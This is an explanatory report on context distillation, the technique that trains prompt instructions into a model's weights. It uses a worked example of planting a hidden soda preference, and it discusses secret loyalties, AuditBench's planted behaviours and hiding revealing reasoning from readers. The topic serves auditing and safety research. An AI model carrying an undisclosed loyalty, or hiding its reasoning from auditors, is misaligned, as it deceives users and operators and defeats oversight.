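# Context distillation: moving a system prompt's instructions, including partiality and loyalty, into a model's weights

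## Prompts, weights and dispositions

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as though a certain text were in its prompt when the text is absent. A developer writes instructions, has the model answer questions with those instructions in the prompt, and then trains it to answer the same way without them. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the technique under that name. The prompt it distilled was fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, but the procedure does not require the instructions to be benign. A developer could also try to distil an instruction to favour one brand of drink or one government.

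### What a prompt does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers set during training, determine how the scores depend on the text. In ordinary use, the weights stay fixed during a conversation and only the text changes.

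A system prompt is text that a developer, or an operator who builds a product on the model, places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. Suppose a model asked to name a soda gives brands A and B a probability of 0.5 each. If the system prompt tells it to prefer A, the same model might give A 0.9 and B 0.1. Askell and colleagues write this as the difference between P(X), the probability of a text X, and P(X|C), its probability given the context C. The weights are the same in both cases, so deleting the instruction returns the probabilities to 0.5 each in the next conversation.

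Fine-tuning, by contrast, is further training. It adjusts the weights in small steps so that chosen outputs become more probable, and the adjusted weights then apply in every conversation, whatever text precedes it. Fine-tuning a model on a prompt's own words does not reproduce the prompt's effect, because it makes similar text more probable without making the model act as if it had just read the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example. A model that has the numbers from 1 to 63 in its context will assign a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the same list will not assign 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it will quickly continue the sequence if someone begins to count. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "recommend brand A" would mainly become more likely to write that sentence, rather than to recommend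 brand A.

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model is expensive, and many of the experiments on context distillation use a cheaper method. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer of the model multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

y = Wx + BAx,

in which B is a tall thin matrix and A a short wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with a shared inner dimension (the rank) of 8, B and A together hold 65,536. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports a reduction in trainable numbers of up to 10,000 times. Developers usually start B at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes in restating the method, so that the adapted model is at first identical to the original. Afterwards they can keep the addition as a separate adapter or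 merge it, replacing W by W + BA, at which point the model runs exactly as fast as before.

### Teacher and student

The word "distillation" is older than its use for prompts. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to transfer what a large, slow model (now called the teacher) had learned to a small, fast one (the student). They trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets, rather than just on its answers. In their example, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives very little probability to "garbage truck", but still many times more than to "carrot". A student trained only on the label "BMW" would not learn this difference.

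Training a small network to match a larger one's soft targets can greatly reduce its errors. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the big one's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every example of the digit 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single number that had made the student answer "3" too rarely, it classified 98.6% of the 3s in the test set correctly. Evidently the teacher's probabilities for other digits carried enough information about 3s. Classifying digits is very different from expressing opinions about politicians, and the result does not show that a partiality would transfer in the same way, but it is a reason not to assume that a student learns only what its training examples are visibly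 about.

When a language model is trained on text sampled from a teacher, each sampled token acts as a hard label. If the teacher gives brand A a probability of 0.9 and the sample contains A, the student receives only the A, and it needs many samples to learn the probability. Soft targets give the student the teacher's probabilities directly, at every token.

In the standard arrangement for context distillation, described in *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026), the teacher and student begin as the same model, but only the teacher has the prompt. The teacher therefore need not be a larger model. This gives three models to distinguish. The starting model is the model before distillation. The prompted model, which acts as the teacher, is the starting model with the system prompt in its context. The distilled model is the student after training, and it runs without the prompt.

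Training needs a measure of how far the student still is from the teacher, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)].

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the soda question, the teacher P gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, while an untrained student Q gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. If the student moves to 0.9 and 0.1, both logarithms become zero and so does the divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match. In the reverse order, KL(Q‖P), the divergence for the original probabilities is 0.51 nats. The order a developer minimises affects what the student learns, and the two main forms of context distillation use different orders. For a whole answer, the divergences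 at each token are added up or averaged.

*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality, which makes a divergence in nats easier to interpret. The probability of any event can differ between P and Q by at most the square root of half the divergence. In the soda example, this bound is 0.43 and the true difference is 0.40. A divergence of 0.02 nats would still allow a difference of ten percentage points.

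Researchers normally report an average over many questions, which can hide partiality that affects only a few of them. If one question in a hundred concerns drinks, and student and teacher agree perfectly on the other ninety-nine, a gap of 0.37 nats on the drinks question adds less than 0.004 nats to the average. A student could therefore match its teacher very well by this measure and still have missed the one instruction that mattered. A student that had acquired the instruction could also look almost unchanged from the starting model.

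### Why developers do it, and what they give up

Most of the reasons for moving a prompt into the weights are practical. A prompt takes up space in the model's context. Askell and colleagues used a 4,600-word prompt with models that could handle 8,192 tokens at a time, so the instructions filled more than half the space before a user had typed anything. Later models accept much longer inputs, which has weakened this reason. But the model must still process the prompt again for each query or hold its intermediate results in memory. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) cite computation and delay as reasons to distill system prompts, especially long ones. The savings are easiest to see with long documents. In a test by Charakorn and colleagues, a small model needed more than 12 gigabytes of additional memory to answer a question about a 128,000-token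 text in its context, but under 50 megabytes when a fast approximation of context distillation had put the text into an adapter.

Another attraction of distillation is stability. A model loses what it picks up from its context when the context is reset, and its output tends to get worse as the context grows. Instructions that apply to every conversation are therefore good candidates for distillation, and Charakorn and colleagues name safety and alignment prompts as prime ones. But every new prompt needs its own round of training, which *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes as too slow for interactive use, so a developer who rewrites the instructions every week will probably leave them in the prompt.

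A developer who distills a prompt gives up legibility. Askell and colleagues count the ease of interpreting a prompt as an advantage of prompting. Someone with access to the prompt can read the sentence about brand A, delete it, and run the model again to see what difference it made. After distillation, the instruction is encoded in small changes to a great many weights, and nobody can read it directly from them. Changing it requires training the model again. A separate LoRA adapter is a partial exception because its owner can detach it, but doing so removes the harmless instructions along with the harmful ones. Once the developer has merged the adapter, a person who holds only the final weights cannot subtract it.

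Ordinary users often cannot see the system prompt either, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) raises the concern that a company deploying an AI agent can give it secret instructions that conflict with what the user wants. Moving instructions into the weights therefore mainly reduces what operators and auditors can see. An operator who builds on somebody else's model writes the system prompt and knows all of it, but will find no trace there of a tendency that came with the weights. Wang and colleagues list the exposure of sensitive instructions to users among the drawbacks of keeping a prompt. Putting those instructions in the weights makes them more confidential for the developer and, for the same reason, harder for auditors to see.

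### Disposition, partiality, loyalty

Distillation leaves a disposition in the weights, a concept philosophers have analyzed fairly carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) starts with a glass that would shatter if struck, and which is fragile even if it never breaks. On the simplest analysis, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Two counterexamples to this analysis fit language models rather well. In the first, packing material masks a glass's fragility, so the glass would survive a blow even though it is still fragile. In the second, a styrofoam dish mimics fragility, because a man who hates the sound of styrofoam tears the dish apart when he hears it struck.

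An instruction in the system prompt to be neutral can mask a preference for brand A that the weights contain, and an instruction to prefer A can produce that preference in a model whose weights contain none. In what follows, "disposition" therefore means only a tendency, produced by the weights alone, to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. The starting model has a disposition to favour A when prompted to. Distillation changes the circumstances that trigger this behaviour, so the distilled model is disposed to favour A when a user asks about drinks.

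The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) quotes an analysis by the philosopher Bernard Gert, on which an agent is impartial in a given respect towards a given group if and only if its actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group they benefit or harm. A claim that a model is impartial must therefore specify the group and the respect. Partiality here means a systematic tilt towards one brand, person, group or view where the task gives no reason for it. A model that recommends the cheapest soda to a user who asked for the cheapest is not partial to the soda's manufacturer. A rough test is to swap the options' names while keeping their merits the same. If the recommendation follows the name, the model is partial.

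Loyalty is more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Loyalty* gives a working definition: a practical disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even at possible sacrifice to oneself, and so to secure the other party's interests or at least not jeopardise them. Whether a language model values anything or can make a sacrifice is disputable, but this report need not settle that, because the entry treats conduct as a better test of loyalty than feeling. Here, loyalty means a disposition to advance a particular party's interests by whatever acts the situation offers. This thin notion is perhaps close to the legal scholar George Fletcher's view of loyalty in dogs, in which a dog that a burglar distracts with a steak is inadequately trained rather than disloyal.

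A loyal model advances the interests of its principal, a term from the law of agency, where an agent owes loyalty to the person it acts for. Such loyalty is not sinister in itself. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) holds that an AI agent ought to be loyal when it deals with other people on someone's behalf and they push back. *Loyal Agents* (2026) adds that this loyalty means being useful to the principal within limits, so an agent that protects its principal by refusing everything does not qualify. The worry is about undeclared loyalties. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users.

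A model that names the same soda whenever someone asks for one, without a prompt telling it to, has a disposition. If the question gave no ground for the choice, the disposition is a partiality. It is not yet a loyalty, because a soda has no interests. The manufacturer does, but to call the model loyal to the manufacturer, we would have to see it do something else for the company, such as softening a summary of a study on sugar. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes a scale from carrying out an action that somebody specified in advance to selecting actions by the model's own judgment. The soda model is at the first end.

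A model that praises its maker's products whenever a user asks for a comparison is harder to classify. The praise may be deserved, so the first test is to swap the product names. If the model still favors whichever product carries its maker's name, it is partial. Its partiality is broader than the soda model's, because it has to work out which products are its maker's. The most useful tests of loyalty are cases where praise doesn't serve the maker's interests. Suppose the maker is about to recall a faulty product and every further sale will cost it money. A model with a fixed habit of praise would keep praising the product, while a loyal model would stop if it knew about the recall.

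The third model looks for ways to help one politician. It sharpens the good lines when asked to edit a speech, and leaves out a story that is awkward for the politician when asked to summarise the week's news. No single act defines the disposition, and an auditor could not predict what the model will do next from a list of everything it has done so far. This is loyalty in the full sense, with the politician as principal. Whether it is also partiality depends on the task. A campaign assistant openly set up to help the candidate has good reason to take sides. The same conduct in a general-purpose assistant is partial, and it is also a secret loyalty if nobody has told the users or the operator.

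## How context distillation works

### The objective

Context distillation reduces one quantity, the KL divergence between the prompted model's output and the student's. In the notation of Askell and colleagues, C is the prompt, X is a text, p₀ is the starting model and p_θ is the student, whose weights θ change during training. The loss, meaning the number that training reduces, is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ).

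Normally the student begins as a copy of p₀, so at the outset the whole loss is due to the prompt.

For an assistant it is more convenient to separate the question x from the answer y. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, write the loss as an average over questions,

L(θ) = E_x [ KL( p₀(y|C,x) ‖ p_θ(y|x) ) ],

where E_x stands for the average. A good deal depends on which questions go into it. With a single question, the student can bring the loss to zero by learning a single answer. Charakorn and colleagues call this query-dependent distillation and warn that it overfits. They speak of internalising a context only when the average runs over many different questions. A student that names Fanta in reply to one exact sentence, and to no other, has memorised a reply and has not taken in an instruction.

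The counting example from Askell and colleagues shows why context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt's own text. A model fine-tuned on the numbers 1 to 63 does not open a new text with 64, because fine-tuning raises P(C), the probability of the list itself, and the list begins with 1. The fine-tuned models became very confident about counting, but more training did not teach them to begin at 64. If the list were distilled instead, the teacher would have it in context at the first position of an empty text and would give nearly all its probability to 64, so the loss would fall only if the student did the same without the list. The student would learn to continue the list without needing to be able to recite it.

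The same failure appears with real documents. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to answer questions about long texts, such as a company's annual report, without having them in its context. When they trained on the raw text, the model could reproduce it almost perfectly but answered other kinds of question badly. Training on conversations about the text, with a context-distillation loss, produced answers about as good as those the model gave with the text in context. The difference can be smaller for short behavioural prompts. Askell and colleagues found that much of distillation's advantage over fine-tuning on the prompt disappeared once they added a small prompt afterwards.

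### Training on the teacher's words or on its probabilities

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted a preference for Fanta in a small language model. In a simplified version of that case, with invented numbers, the prompted model is asked for a favourite soda and answers Fanta with probability 0.90, Coke with 0.06 and Pepsi with 0.04. The starting model's probabilities for Fanta, Coke and Pepsi are 0.02, 0.60 and 0.38.

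The simplest way to distill the prompt is to fine-tune on text the teacher has written. The developer gives the starting model the system prompt and the question, samples an answer, then deletes the system prompt and trains the student to give that answer to the question alone. For a sampled answer y, the loss is −ln p_θ(y|x), the ordinary cross-entropy of fine-tuning. Averaged over many samples, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the teacher, so Mu and colleagues treat such a dataset as an approximation to the KL objective.

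Training on sampled answers is noisy. With a softmax, each training step pushes a token's score up or down in proportion to the gap between its target probability and its current one. If the sampled answer is Fanta, the target for Fanta is 1 and the push is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. But six samples in a hundred are Coke, and each of these raises Coke's score and slightly lowers Fanta's. The pushes on Fanta average out to 0.88, the gap between 0.90 and 0.02, but only over many samples.

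Matching the teacher's probabilities gives the push of 0.88 at once. Both models process the same fixed text, and the developer compares their full distributions at every token. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) say in *Learning by Distilling Context* that training on single sampled tokens wastes the information in the teacher's probabilities and makes updates noisy. But full distributions take a lot of storage, because each position in the text needs a number for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 or 100,000. Askell and colleagues stored only the 50 most probable tokens at each position and combined the rest into one extra category. Snell and colleagues drew 100 sample tokens from the teacher at each position and used their frequencies. A token with a true probability of 1% will be missing from such a sample about 37% of the time. Either method easily preserves a preference as strong as the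 one for Fanta, but might lose a slight preference for an unlikely token.

When the targets are probabilities, the training text doesn't have to be a good answer, or an answer at all. Askell and colleagues used a half-and-half mixture of ordinary pretraining text and questions from the website Stack Exchange. They ran it once through their largest prompted model, with 52 billion weights, and trained students of every size on the stored probabilities, so the smaller students had a much larger teacher. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, had a model write questions and answers with increased sampling randomness, and accepted that some passages would be garbled. Ordinary fine-tuning would train the student to produce the garbled words, but their method uses those words only as input and trains the student to match the teacher's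 predictions of what comes next. If the teacher recovers after a bad word, the student learns to do the same.

Their implementation needs only one network in memory. The network is the teacher when its LoRA adapter is off and the context is present, and the student when the adapter is on and the context is removed. They also divide all scores by a temperature above 1 before the softmax, which flattens the distributions. At a temperature of 2, the prompted model's probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 become 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, so the brands it avoids count for more in the comparison.

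How much it helps to train on the teacher's probabilities instead of sampled tokens depends on the task. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested both losses on the same synthetic conversations, so only the loss differed. On translation from Kalamang, a language with few written sources, the chrF score, which measures overlap in short runs of characters, rose from 24.9 with sampled tokens to 33.5 with the teacher's probabilities. On questions about medical records, the gain was 3.7 percentage points. Both tasks test knowledge, but sampling loses much less information when the model is learning a one-word preference.

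### On-policy distillation and the order of the divergence

Both procedures above are off-policy when the prompted model writes the training text. In use, the distilled model continues its own text, which can differ from the text it was trained on. Suppose it begins an answer with "Coke". The prompted model seldom begins that way, so its sampled answers contain few examples of what it would do next, which might well be to change the subject to Fanta. The distilled model has therefore had little practice at continuing after this mistake. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias, and it is Ye and colleagues' main objection to off-policy context distillation.

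In their on-policy version, the student writes the training text. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The student receives a question without the prompt and writes a complete answer.
2. The teacher processes the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes its own probabilities at every token of that answer.
3. At each token, the program computes the divergence between the two distributions.
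4. The student's weights change so as to reduce the average.

With p_T for the teacher, |y| for the length of the answer and y_<t for the tokens before position t, the loss is

L(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( p_θ(·|x, y_<t) ‖ p_T(·|C, x, y_<t) ) ],

where the average runs over questions x and over answers y that the student has written. By default the teacher stays frozen or changes only now and then. Ye and colleagues also allow a version in which teacher and student share the same weights and change together, so the target moves as training proceeds.

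The loss now uses the reverse KL divergence, which puts the student first, whereas Askell and colleagues used the forward KL, which puts the teacher first. Each order naturally suits a different source of text. The forward divergence over whole answers equals the sum of the token-by-token divergences, averaged over answers drawn from the teacher. For the reverse divergence, the answers must come from the student. A developer can still combine either order with either source of text, and the loss is zero in every case when the two models match exactly.

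The orders differ in how they rate a student that falls short. For the starting model in the soda example, the forward KL is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.02) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.60) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.38) = 3.43 − 0.14 − 0.09 = 3.20 nats,

and the reverse KL is

0.02 ln(0.02/0.90) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.06) + 0.38 ln(0.38/0.04) = −0.08 + 1.38 + 0.86 = 2.16 nats.

Nearly all of the forward figure comes from Fanta, which has a high probability under the teacher and a low one under the student. The reverse figure comes from Coke and Pepsi, which are likely under the student and unlikely under the teacher. The next comparison is between two imperfect students, one that almost always answers Fanta and one that gives Fanta the highest probability but spreads more of the rest over other answers.

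| | Fanta | Coke | Pepsi | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Starting model | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 3.20 | 2.16 |
| One-sided student | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Hedging student | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The two orders rank these students differently. Under forward KL, the hedging student is closer to the teacher, because the one-sided student almost never gives two answers that the teacher sometimes gives. Under reverse KL, the one-sided student is closer, because the hedging student gives Coke about four times as often as the teacher does. Forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Ye and colleagues argue that a student too weak to copy its teacher fully will, under forward KL, spread its probability too widely and produce answers the teacher would not give. When the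 prompt asks for partiality, the opposite risk matters as much. A student that cannot match the teacher exactly may, under reverse KL, become more one-sided than the prompted model.

With reverse KL, a student is also slow to learn something it almost never does. Under forward KL, the push on Fanta's score is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. Under reverse KL, it is the student's probability for Fanta, 0.02, multiplied by the sum of the divergence and ln(0.90/0.02), or about 0.12. If the starting model had given Fanta a probability of only 0.0002, the forward push would have been 0.90 and the reverse push about 0.002. Ye and colleagues also restrict the sum to the student's most probable tokens, so a brand outside that group would gain only indirectly, as training pushed the others down. Common training algorithms rescale their steps, which somewhat reduces these differences. The Fanta example is also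 not a hard case, because the model already names the soda one time in fifty.

In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the on-policy method generally did better than off-policy distillation. The two methods differ in both the source of the text and the direction of the divergence, so this comparison alone cannot establish which difference was responsible.

The choice of method also depends on what a developer controls. Talaei and colleagues note that someone who supplies only training data can still transmit a bias through the teacher's text or its stored probabilities. On-policy distillation requires access to the training process, because the student has to write new answers as training changes it.

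### What the questions contribute

Suppose both models are asked for seven times eight, and each gives 56 a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest in the same way. Every ratio inside the logarithms is 1, so the divergence is zero in both directions. The pushes are also zero because each target probability equals the current one, so the student learns nothing about Fanta or arithmetic from the question. Kujanpää and colleagues therefore look for questions where the context greatly changes the answer. They think questions only distantly related to the context do no harm but make training less efficient.

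This holds only when the targets are full probabilities. Suppose both models give "tea" and "coffee" a probability of 50% each. If the developer trains on a sampled answer of "tea", the student's probability for "tea" rises, although it already matched the teacher's. A later sample of "coffee" lowers it again. Kujanpää and colleagues attribute some of the forgetting that fine-tuning causes to these disturbances. They also add a second term to the loss, which compares the student with the unprompted teacher on unrelated instructions and so keeps the rest of the student's behaviour from changing.

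Exact agreement is probably rare. A system prompt about Fanta may slightly shift the probabilities even in an answer about something else, and a student trained on full probabilities learns the small shifts as well as the large ones. Talaei and colleagues cite work in which a preference passed to a student through text with no visible connection to that preference.

The questions also determine when the new behaviour appears. Snell and colleagues trained a student on four classification tasks. The teacher saw the instructions for each task, while the student saw only a number in their place. They then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. In one version, they paired each instruction only with texts from its own task. The student got 68% right with the correct number and 61% with the wrong one, so it was mostly ignoring the number and recognising the kind of text. In the other version,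 they mixed all four kinds of text under every number. Accuracy was then 70% with the correct number and 16% with the wrong one, as expected if the number decides the task. In both versions, the student learned whatever cue was enough to predict the teacher's answer. If a developer distilled a preference for Fanta using only questions from a party-planning service, the student might tie the preference to parties, and a test using supermarket questions could fail to detect it.

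Snell and colleagues also train the student to skip the teacher's reasoning. Their teacher receives detailed instructions and reasons in a scratchpad before giving a final answer. A function they call the answer extractor removes the reasoning, and the student learns to go straight from the bare question to the answer. In one experiment, the teacher added eight-digit numbers step by step, while the student had to give the total at once. Developers don't have to remove the reasoning, and for their mathematics experiments, Ye and colleagues trained students that still reason at length before they answer. But if a prompted model reasoned in its scratchpad about which answer would help Fanta's manufacturer, a student trained with Snell and colleagues' method would learn the conclusion without the reasoning, and a reader of its output would not see the most revealing part.

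### Demonstrations and descriptions

Researchers who want to plant a behaviour in a model often use methods that resemble context distillation but have a different objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used two such methods in *AuditBench* to build test models for auditors, one set from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and another from Qwen 3 14B.

In transcript distillation, the developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues generated these conversations by prompting a different model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to show the behaviour. Unlike in context distillation, the teacher isn't the starting model with a prompt. The student may therefore pick up the other model's style along with the behaviour, and Kujanpää and colleagues give this mismatch as a reason for using the same model as teacher and student. The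 sampling also differs, because Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated procedure to draw out clear demonstrations of the behaviour. If a prompted model names Fanta nine times in ten, and the developer keeps only the answers that name it, every answer the student trains on names Fanta. Transcript distillation can therefore reproduce a behaviour, but not necessarily at the frequency the prompt would have produced.

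In synthetic document fine-tuning, the training text describes a behaviour without demonstrating it. Sheshadri and colleagues generated documents about fictional evaluations in which evaluators observed the behaviour in an assistant called PRISM-4. They trained the model on these documents, then gave it a system prompt that identified it as PRISM-4 but did not mention the behaviour. The model behaved as the documents described.

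Unlike in the counting example, training on text about a behaviour did change behaviour here. The counting models trained on a single sequence that contained nothing about what a reader should do. These documents were numerous and varied, and they all linked a named assistant with a way of acting, which the system prompt then elicited. The distinction between describing a behaviour and producing it is therefore less strict than the counting example suggests. With descriptions, though, the model has to work out the conduct for itself, and no term in the loss compares that conduct with a prompted model's.

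### Prompts turned into vectors, and networks that write adapters

Other methods keep the aim of context distillation but store the result outside the model's ordinary weights. They rely on the key-value cache used with transformers, the design behind most language models. For every token, each layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the software stores in the cache. When the model processes a later token, it averages the earlier tokens' values, and the keys determine how much each one counts. Once the vectors are stored, the software no longer needs the words of the prompt.

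Mu and colleagues train a model to compress a prompt into one or more special "gist tokens". They insert these tokens between the prompt and the question and block every later token from drawing on the prompt directly, so information from the prompt can reach the answer only through the gist tokens. Because they trained the model on about 105,000 different tasks, it can compress a new prompt without further training. They describe the method as context distillation over a whole distribution of prompts. The model processes the prompt once and caches only the gist tokens' vectors, which made prompts up to 26 times shorter. With hand-written instructions unlike those in training, a 7-billion-weight model using a single gist token won 45.8% of comparisons against one that had the full prompt, with ChatGPT as the judge, where 50% would be parity.

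A cartridge is a small set of key and value vectors that the developer trains directly and places before the input, like a learned prompt. The model's own weights stay frozen. Eyuboglu and colleagues introduced cartridges for long documents. The model holds a conversation with itself about a passage, and training then fits the vectors so that the model with the cartridge matches the model with the passage in context. The loss is the forward KL, summed over the tokens of the conversation, and *Cartridges++* (2026) gives the same loss. This is context distillation in the full sense, except that the result is stored in the cartridge instead of the model's weights. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) gives compression ratios of 10 to 100.

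Where the context is stored also affects the rest of the model's behaviour. When Eyuboglu and colleagues stored a document in a LoRA adapter, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as they enlarged the adapter. With cartridges, it fell only to 54.3% over a similar range of sizes. A developer can restore the starting model by removing a cartridge or an unmerged adapter. Auditors can also use cartridges to reveal hidden biases, as Talaei and colleagues do.

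The slow part in all this, gist tokens apart, is training anew for every prompt. Doc-to-LoRA, the method of Charakorn and colleagues, moves that work into a second network, a hypernetwork, whose output is a set of weights for the first. The hypernetwork H takes in the vectors that the frozen model computes while processing a text c, and produces the matrices B and A of a LoRA adapter for each layer. Its training minimises

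KL( p_θ(y|x,c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y|x) ),

averaged over many texts as well as many questions. Only the hypernetwork's weights change. Afterwards it can turn a new text into an adapter in a single pass, in under a second. For long texts it processes the pieces separately and stacks the resulting adapters. In one test Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in a long text. The hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, yet its adapters let the model recall the number almost perfectly from texts of up to about 40,000.

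On SQuAD, a standard test of reading comprehension, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it had with the passage in its context. These tests measure recall, so they don't show whether a hypernetwork could turn an instruction to take sides into an equally good adapter. A system prompt of that kind also has no equivalent of the hidden number to check the answer against. If a hypernetwork could do this, the cost of training would no longer discourage a developer from distilling a prompt that changes every week.

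### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also trains with a prompt that is later removed, but it is meant to keep a trait out of the weights. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) start with training data that shows an unwanted trait. They put a system prompt asking for that trait before each example, fine-tune as usual, and then run the model without the prompt. In their simplest test, the data consisted of mathematics answers in Spanish, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. After fine-tuning with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

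Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the weights to change. The arithmetic in the soda example is consistent with this. A model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so the gap between the target and the current probability is small, and training changes the weights only slightly. As in the seven times eight example, the model already agrees with the target, but here the agreement comes from the prompt.

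One of their experiments supports this explanation rather directly. They taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. A system prompt that merely gave one of these names worked as an inoculation after the model had learned that name's association, but not before.

In context distillation, the teacher has the prompt and the student does not, so training has to change the student's weights to reproduce the prompt's effect. In inoculation, the student has the prompt during training, so its weights need to change little. Suppose a developer has a large set of conversations in which an assistant recommends Fanta because a one-line system prompt asked it to. If the developer trains a model on these conversations with the prompt included, the model should have only a weak preference for Fanta when the prompt is absent. If the developer deletes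 the prompt from every conversation before training, the model should learn to prefer Fanta without being prompted.

Inoculation does not protect a model completely. Tan and colleagues also trained models on data full of insecure code, which can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Inoculation greatly reduced this effect when the model ran with a neutral prompt. But a system prompt telling the model that it writes insecure code could still bring back the wider malice, even though that prompt was not used in training and did not ask for malice.

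## How closely the distilled model matches the prompted one

A distilled model can match the prompted one in at least four ways. It can get the same average score, give each answer with the same probability, follow an instruction under the same conditions, or keep agreeing with the prompted model on inputs unlike those in training. Two models that gave every answer with the same probability on every possible input would match in all four ways. But researchers can test only some inputs, and they mostly report averages, so a distilled model can pass a test for one kind of match and fail a test for another.

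### Four senses of fidelity

An equal average score is the easiest match to achieve. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) bases a formal definition on it. A model has approximately internalised a slower process, such as answering with a prompt, if it runs faster and its average loss on a given distribution of questions is within a small number ε of the process's. Suppose the prompted model and the distilled model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the loss counts errors, the distilled model meets this definition however small ε is. But the two models may fail on different questions, so one could be right and the other wrong on as many as 40 of the 100.

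Matching the distribution of answers is harder than matching the most frequent answer. Suppose a prompted model names Fanta nine times in ten and the distilled model always names it. A test that records only each model's most frequent answer would score them the same. Measuring the KL divergence between them would detect the difference, provided the test includes questions about soda.

When an instruction has exceptions, the measured match depends on which conditions are tested. For example, a system prompt might say to recommend Fanta except to users who mention diabetes. If one user in fifty mentions it, a student that ignores the exception can still agree with the prompted model in 98% of conversations. A similar failure was hard to see in the task-number experiment by Snell and colleagues. Their two students scored almost the same with the correct number, somewhat below the teacher's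 81%. Only the test with the wrong number showed that one of them was mostly ignoring the number.

In a video experiment in *Prior-as-Skill* (2026), the distilled model failed on unfamiliar inputs. The teacher had extra information about the usual order of events, while the student, a small vision-language model, had only the video frames. The student answered almost perfectly on sequences like those in training, but did little better than chance when the decisive frames were missing and only knowledge of the usual order could have helped. It had learned almost nothing about that order because the frames had been enough to predict the teacher's answers throughout training.

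### Early comparisons

The earliest results are mostly average scores. Askell and colleagues had their models continue 1,000 text openings, half of them labelled toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector. Prompting and context distillation reduced toxicity by similar amounts in the larger models. The two methods also gave similar results on many, but not all, of the alignment tests.

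Human raters chatted with the prompted model and its distilled copy at once, choosing the more helpful and honest reply. They preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, a lead of about 20 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence that distillation had made the model somewhat worse. However, the raters also hardly distinguished models with 13 billion weights from models with 52 billion. Askell and colleagues do not believe those models were equally capable, and they blame the raters' training and incentives. The raters may therefore have underestimated the loss from distillation too.

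Snell and colleagues measured a clearer shortfall. The teacher's prompt described the task and gave two good examples and two bad ones, while the student saw only the input. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Averaged over ten tasks, the student's score rose from 9.0 before distillation to 34.7 afterwards, compared with 43.4 for the teacher. Distillation recovered about three quarters of the improvement that came from the prompt.

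They also distilled explanations of why certain answers were right or wrong. Across the ten tasks, the student's gain from this correlated with the teacher's gain from having the explanations in its prompt (r = 0.75). This is expected given the objective, because if an instruction hardly changes the prompted model's answers, the student has little to learn from it, and a faithful copy will ignore the instruction too.

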